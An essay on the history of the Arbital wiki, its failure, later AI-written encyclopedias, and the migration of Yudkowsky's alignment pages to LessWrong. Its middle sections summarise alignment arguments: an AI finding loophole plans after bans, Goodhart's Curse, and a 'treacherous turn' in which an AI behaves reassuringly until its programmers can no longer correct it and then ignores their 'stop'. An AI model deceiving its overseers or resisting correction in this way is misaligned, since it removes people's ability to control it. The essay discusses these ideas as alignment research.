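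The failure is therefore good evidence about the site people could use in 2016, which asked volunteers for hard work and gave them little in return, but weak evidence about a site with Yudkowsky's incentives, which nobody has seen succeed or fail. Still, there is reason to doubt those incentives, because a high karma score is worth having only if other people notice it, and a new site has few users. Unless the unpublished design dealt with this, the first hundred writers would have found the site nearly as empty.

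The failure is stronger evidence against the plan for building Arbital than against the idea itself. Andreev thought almost every feature except the personal reading orders was modular, so the team could have tested many of them separately. Yudkowsky expected users to come only once enough of the whole was in place, and only he could tell when that was. Under those conditions, no small team could have tested the idea before running out of money or patience.

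### Later wikis

People planning other wikis have since used Arbital as a warning. In May 2021 Max Daniel, explaining a grant to a wiki for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, listed Arbital among similar projects that had failed or provided only limited value. Sempere (2021) quoted this in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, which looked at how the new wiki was doing. The new wiki had an advantage over Arbital because it was part of a forum that people already visited.

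The wiki was still short of volunteers. Its paid lead, Pablo Stafforini, had written 65,000 of its roughly 115,000 words, and volunteers had written 18,000. Most of the rest came from an older site. Stafforini had made 2,142 edits, the next most active editor 734, and the third 49. An editing festival attracted well over a hundred people, but most of them did not edit any of the wiki's articles. Sempere noted that less experienced members could get similar benefits from writing posts and comments on the forum. Stafforini worked between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year on the wiki, about as long as all its readers together spent reading it. He had suffered some burnout, perhaps because he felt that people did not appreciate the work. Sempere still thought the wiki was probably worth funding, because the value of a project like this might take several years to become clear.

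The grant-makers had solved part of Arbital's problem by paying a writer. *Wikipedia, but written by AIs*, an August 2025 LessWrong post that links to Andreev's account, proposed having AI systems write and edit every article, so that the number of volunteers would no longer limit the work. They would begin with the thousand topics that Wikipedia's editors consider most important. The AI systems could write one version of an article for a 12-year-old, another for an adult, and perhaps a third for experts, much as Arbital's lenses were meant to. People could comment on the articles but not edit them directly.

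An AI system can easily explain logarithms to Alice, Bob and Charlie in turn, which makes Yuan's objections much less important. It could also do this in a private chat, without an encyclopedia, but the post argued that everyone should be able to read the same public text, so that the AI could not simply tell each reader what they wanted to hear. Some commenters doubted that an AI could write reliable articles from scratch and thought it would do better at adapting existing ones for particular readers.

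Elon Musk's company xAI launched an encyclopedia of this kind, Grokipedia, about two months later. In *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, Gildersleve (2025) thought it compared poorly with Wikipedia, partly because it was a closed platform and lacked many of Wikipedia's interactive functions. xAI did not need volunteers to write the articles, but it also left out much of what Jan believed kept Wikipedia's volunteers contributing.

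## What the alignment pages say and where they went (2018 to 2026)

Arbital's alignment pages stayed online when Andreev closed the company in early 2018. Yudkowsky had written most of them. He wrote a quarter of a million words on the site, mainly about alignment but also about mathematics, including the Bayes guide. Nate Soares posted copies of his blog essays there, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who often disagreed with Yudkowsky, posted essays on controlling AI. Volunteers wrote many of the mathematics pages. A surviving list of Arbital pages, ranked by likes, includes Eric Rogstad's claim that a space colony would protect against AI about as well as a warm scarf, as well as pages by Patrick Stevens on free groups and Adele Lopez on vectors.

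In August 2016 MIRI planned for Yudkowsky to spend part of his time writing about alignment theory. By early 2017 MIRI had a large amount of material ready for a set of overviews and was starting to edit it, which it expected to take a long time. Much of this material was probably on Arbital, though MIRI's review of the year did not mention the site.

Some of the best-known pages explain ideas that are older than Arbital. Researchers had already published on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The four ideas below are closer to being Yudkowsky's own, although he based some of them on earlier ideas.

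### Nearest unblocked strategy

If programmers forbid the plan that an AI rates highest, the AI will tend to choose the most similar plan that the rule does not cover. Yudkowsky called this the nearest unblocked strategy.

In his example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from its score for doing that. The AI switches to cocaine. They ban every drug on the official schedule, and it starts looking for a new drug. After more patches, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. The programmers ban that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. It seems to behave well until it is too capable for them to edit and discovers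 that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Yudkowsky expected this only if the AI was searching for whatever best achieved its goal, the domain was too complicated for anyone to list all the near-equivalents of a forbidden plan, and the programmers could not specify exactly what they valued. A tic-tac-toe program built to avoid the centre square will not find a loophole, because anyone can check the other eight squares. He also pointed to businesses, which often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by adopting the closest legal alternative.

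Christiano found the argument sensible but doubted that it described a problem anyone would face. To him, maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions one at a time looked "totally doomed", so reasonable people would not build such a system. He took the example as a reason to reject the whole design. Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced AI systems would maximise anything over a wide range of options. He expected even the systems Christiano favoured, which would choose actions by how much a human would approve of them, to maximise in this way once someone worked out the details.

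Christiano was largely right about the designs. Developers now train language models on examples and on judgements of their answers, rather than writing out a definition of happiness with a list of banned drugs. Yudkowsky's question remains open, because a model trained to score well with a judge may still find answers that the judge overrates.

### Goodhart's Curse

In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky combined two older ideas to try to explain why a powerful search would keep finding such errors. Goodhart's Law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines than they needed. The optimizer's curse, from decision analysis, concerns the estimates of someone who always picks the option that looks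 best.

Suppose an agent has 100 options, all worth exactly zero, and estimates the value of each with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Only about one estimate in 160 is too high by more than 2.5, but among 100 estimates there is a nearly even chance that at least one is. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, so on average it expects to gain about 2.5 and gets nothing. A wider search increases the average overestimate, which is about 1.5 with 10 options and 3.2 with 1,000.

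This agent is disappointed but has lost nothing by its choice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* made this point and added that if some options were better, picking the highest estimate would still help on average. That is true when all the estimates are equally noisy but can fail when they are not.

Yudkowsky gave an example in which an agent chooses among ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good options is usually about $12. Each bad option has a better than one-in-three chance of looking better than that, so at least one of them does about nine times in ten. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate therefore loses about $17 on average,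 compared with $5 for one that picks at random.

The standard remedy is to distrust very high estimates, especially noisy ones. This works if the agent knows how noisy each estimate is and what values are plausible to begin with. Yudkowsky objected that an agent searching a very large space would also find any options for which those assumptions are wrong.

He then applied the argument to an AI's goals. Let V be what humans truly value and U the measure that the AI maximises. Even if U is right on average, the options with the highest U will tend to be ones where U overstates V. This can happen without the AI being hostile or knowing that V exists.

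Yudkowsky argued that the obvious answer, having the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of what people want and keep learning, would protect people only while the AI was weak. Programmers would still have to define what U was estimating, a formal target he called T. Learning brings U closer to T but does not reduce any difference between T and V. Suppose the programmers define T in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a person shouting "stop!" as useful evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that T, as defined, means giving people heroin. It now has nothing left to learn about T, so it ignores the shouting.

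Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. If U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, for example, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V, and the result will probably be very good, just less good than U suggested. The arithmetic therefore shows that a powerful optimiser will be overconfident. To show that it will cause a disaster, one also has to argue that the errors in a real goal are very large somewhere within the AI's reach. Yudkowsky thought they would be, because something like tiny molecular smiley faces would score highest on a goal such as producing smiles but be worth nothing to anyone.

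He suggested two partial defences. An AI could optimise only mildly, painting one car pink when asked and then stopping, or it could keep to plans similar to ones people had already approved. Either would narrow the search, though an error in the definition of "mild" or "similar" could bring the problem back.

Other researchers soon developed the idea. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, another LessWrong post, started from Yudkowsky's definition and divided the curse into three mechanisms. The first is the statistical effect in the 100-option example. A later version, which replaced the post, had at least four mechanisms.

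### Context disaster

In Arbital's *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky argued that testing an AI while it is still weak may not reveal a bad goal, because good behaviour in those tests is little evidence of how a more powerful version of the same system would behave. He compared this to drawing samples from one barrel to make predictions about another. If the barrels are similar, the samples may be informative, but they provide no statistical guarantee.

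He began with a fable about an AI that its programmers train to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it learns to tickle people with simple robots, and the programmers patch that. Then it learns about heroin from Wikipedia. By now it understands its programmers well enough to predict that they would change its goal if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves as reassuringly as it can until they can no longer stop it.

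The fable contains two kinds of failure, which Yudkowsky also defined more formally. He assigned a value of zero to never running the AI. In the first kind, the programmers and the AI both expect its best available plan to score above zero for humans, and they are right while it has few options. When it gains more options, the same goal leads it to choose a plan that scores below zero. In the second kind, a treacherous turn, the AI expects a score below zero from the start, and only the programmers expect a better one. Yudkowsky added a looser third category for parts of an AI that start to behave strangely when they do more computation.

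The philosopher John Danaher had considered one objection to catastrophe scenarios strong: people could test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it. He worried that if a treacherous turn was possible, no amount of empirical evidence could rule one out. Yudkowsky later answered in *Context disaster* with a story about a con man. Suppose you will make a deal on Wednesday in which a stranger either gives you a billion dollars or steals ten billion. You cannot learn which by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an altruist.

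Yudkowsky accepted that other evidence might help, such as a permanent record of the AI's thoughts that captured its first intention to hide something. His argument is therefore narrower than Danaher feared. It also depends on the AI understanding that it is being tested and caring about what happens afterwards, so tests of a system that does neither can still be informative.

The name did not catch on. Yudkowsky was still asking readers for a better one, and LessWrong's editors now describe the idea as "misgeneralization", meaning that good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations. That term fits the first kind of failure better than the second, because an AI that deliberately waits has not misjudged a new situation.

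### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

People also try to predict what very capable AI systems would do, and Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives them a rule for this. An agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict.

Epistemic efficiency is about beliefs. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect its guess to be 10% too high, because it could make any correction that you could. Yudkowsky compared this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall over the next month.

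An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if its choices serve its own goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of. Suppose someone predicts that such an AI, built to make paperclips, would do X, and you notice that Y would produce more paperclips. You can conclude that it will not do X, unless Y has a flaw or X has an advantage that you missed. You cannot conclude that it will do Y, because it may have found something better still. An ordinary chess player should likewise take a strange move by a chess program as a sign that the move has an advantage they missed.

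Yudkowsky used the definition to argue against people who had suggested that corporations are superintelligences. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive investors had long considered a mistake. In such cases, outsiders could see the error while the company kept making it.

A commenter objected that this missed the point of the comparison. The commenter argued that an AI could be dangerous if it was better than humans at some things, and that nothing special happens when it surpasses them at everything. The commenter also thought problems in aligning organisations might still teach people something about aligning AI. Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency was often a stronger assumption than an argument needed, but defended it as a compact answer to people who imagine a brilliant AI making obvious mistakes. The commenter seems right about corporations, because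 a dangerous AI might lack efficiency just as they do.

### The site's decline and the mirrors

In *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev had predicted that MIRI would probably adopt the site for its own use if the venture failed, because Yudkowsky relied heavily on its features. In *Arbital postmortem*, he planned to give MIRI all the software and intellectual property. He also thought Arbital would probably become open source, since a few people, including an investor, had asked for that.

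There is no sign that anyone published the code. MIRI does seem to have taken over the site, because LessWrong's staff later worked with MIRI to move the pages. But nobody maintained it well. Patrick Stevens, who had written much of its mathematics, asked for a copy of the data around 2018 and was told providing one would be too difficult.

By mid-2019 Arbital was so slow and hard to search that a LessWrong user, emmab, wrote a program to copy it. The first copy had plain web pages that people could browse locally, but it left out some material, including Yudkowsky's long dialogue on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction. A second version restored missing pages and fixed the formulas and links. At first emmab kept the program off GitHub and disabled the part that downloaded pages, so that people would not put more load on Arbital. The program later appeared on GitHub, and it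 is easy to mistake for Arbital's own software.

Another user put the copy online, and GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, added Arbital to the sites it displays. Its version loaded quickly, but readers could not choose between lenses or use the probability votes on claims. People linked to it anyway for years. The original site kept getting worse. Its search broke, and restrictions on Google's hosting service made it very hard to repair.

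When emmab posted the first copy, one commenter took it as further evidence that Arbital's "fancy wiki features" had never added much, and guessed that they made the writing at most 30% more valuable than it would have been in an existing format on an existing site. The later history of the pages gives this guess some support. Readers of the mirrors had lost most of the features and still found the alignment articles worth reading. Those articles mostly have one version, for one kind of reader, so they lost little when copied. The Bayes guide depended more on the software because it offered different routes for different readers. The features may also have helped Yudkowsky write, a benefit that wouldn't be visible in a copy of the pages.

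### The move to LessWrong

On 20 February 2025 four members of LessWrong's team, RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby, announced that they had moved Arbital's public pages to their own site. By then nobody could register on Arbital or log in, and pages often failed to load. The team had decided not to keep Arbital running. Their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, describes which features they rebuilt and which they only preserved.

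| Arbital feature | On LessWrong since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lenses | Rebuilt as tabs, which any user can add to a page |
| Summaries | Rebuilt; writers can add several for the preview that appears over a link |
| Claims | Replaced by LessWrong's own earlier prediction feature, which the team revived |
| Likes | Rebuilt; they show who gave them and decide the order of pages in the index |
| Links to unwritten pages | Rebuilt, in red |
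| Paths and guides | Read-only, on imported pages |
| Requisites | Read-only, on imported pages |

The rebuilt features are useful on a single page, where a second lens or a better summary helps readers even if nobody writes anything else. Paths and requisites, which Arbital's programmers spent much of 2016 on, need many connected pages, and LessWrong's writers cannot use them for new work.

The purpose of lenses also changed. Arbital had meant them for readers with different backgrounds and had asked writers not to use them for disagreements, but LessWrong's team introduced them as "opinionated tabs". A supporter commented that someone who rewrites a Wikipedia article usually ends up fighting its previous editor, and that a separate lens avoids this. The commenter called deciding which edits to accept the central problem of any wiki, but added that a wiki first had to get people to care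 about it.

Yudkowsky's articles are now on a wiki that anyone can join, but the team hosting them treats them more like essays. It set a higher bar for edits to the best imported pages, especially those written in one author's voice.

The team also promised to redirect arbital.com links to the matching LessWrong pages once Yudkowsky approved, and hoped to do this within a few weeks. No one seems to have announced later that the redirects were working.

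### The reading list

Because the alignment pages had no set order, Ruby and RobertM published a reading list on the same day. The LessWrong team picked about twenty pages that it found most engaging and valuable, and paid some test readers to review the choices. It put the strongest pages first, except where that would make readers miss a major prerequisite. Arbital's software was supposed to work out an order like this for each reader, but the LessWrong team made a single list by hand for everyone.

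The first tier has 19 entries. The first is about the state of mind needed to build a safe AI, and the last is an introduction to economics for AI researchers worried about unemployment. Context disaster is third, efficiency seventh and nearest unblocked strategy tenth. Goodhart's Curse is in a second tier of pages that the team considered equally good but harder or of interest to fewer readers. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or the order.

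A LessWrong editor later added the list to the site's curated posts. The editor had gained a clearer understanding even of familiar ideas such as corrigibility, and thought that the concept of efficiency, which was new to them, would be useful for thinking about increasingly powerful AI. LessWrong was praising its own new material, but the editor was specific about what a well-read person could still learn from pages that were eight or nine years old.

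Most comments on the import announcement were about menus, names and buttons, but one reader wanted to argue with Yudkowsky's reasoning about instrumental goals, which an AI would pursue as a means to something else. When the reader clicked "comment", the article disappeared and a message appeared asking for suggestions to improve the wiki page. Someone replied, agreeing that the design should probably change.
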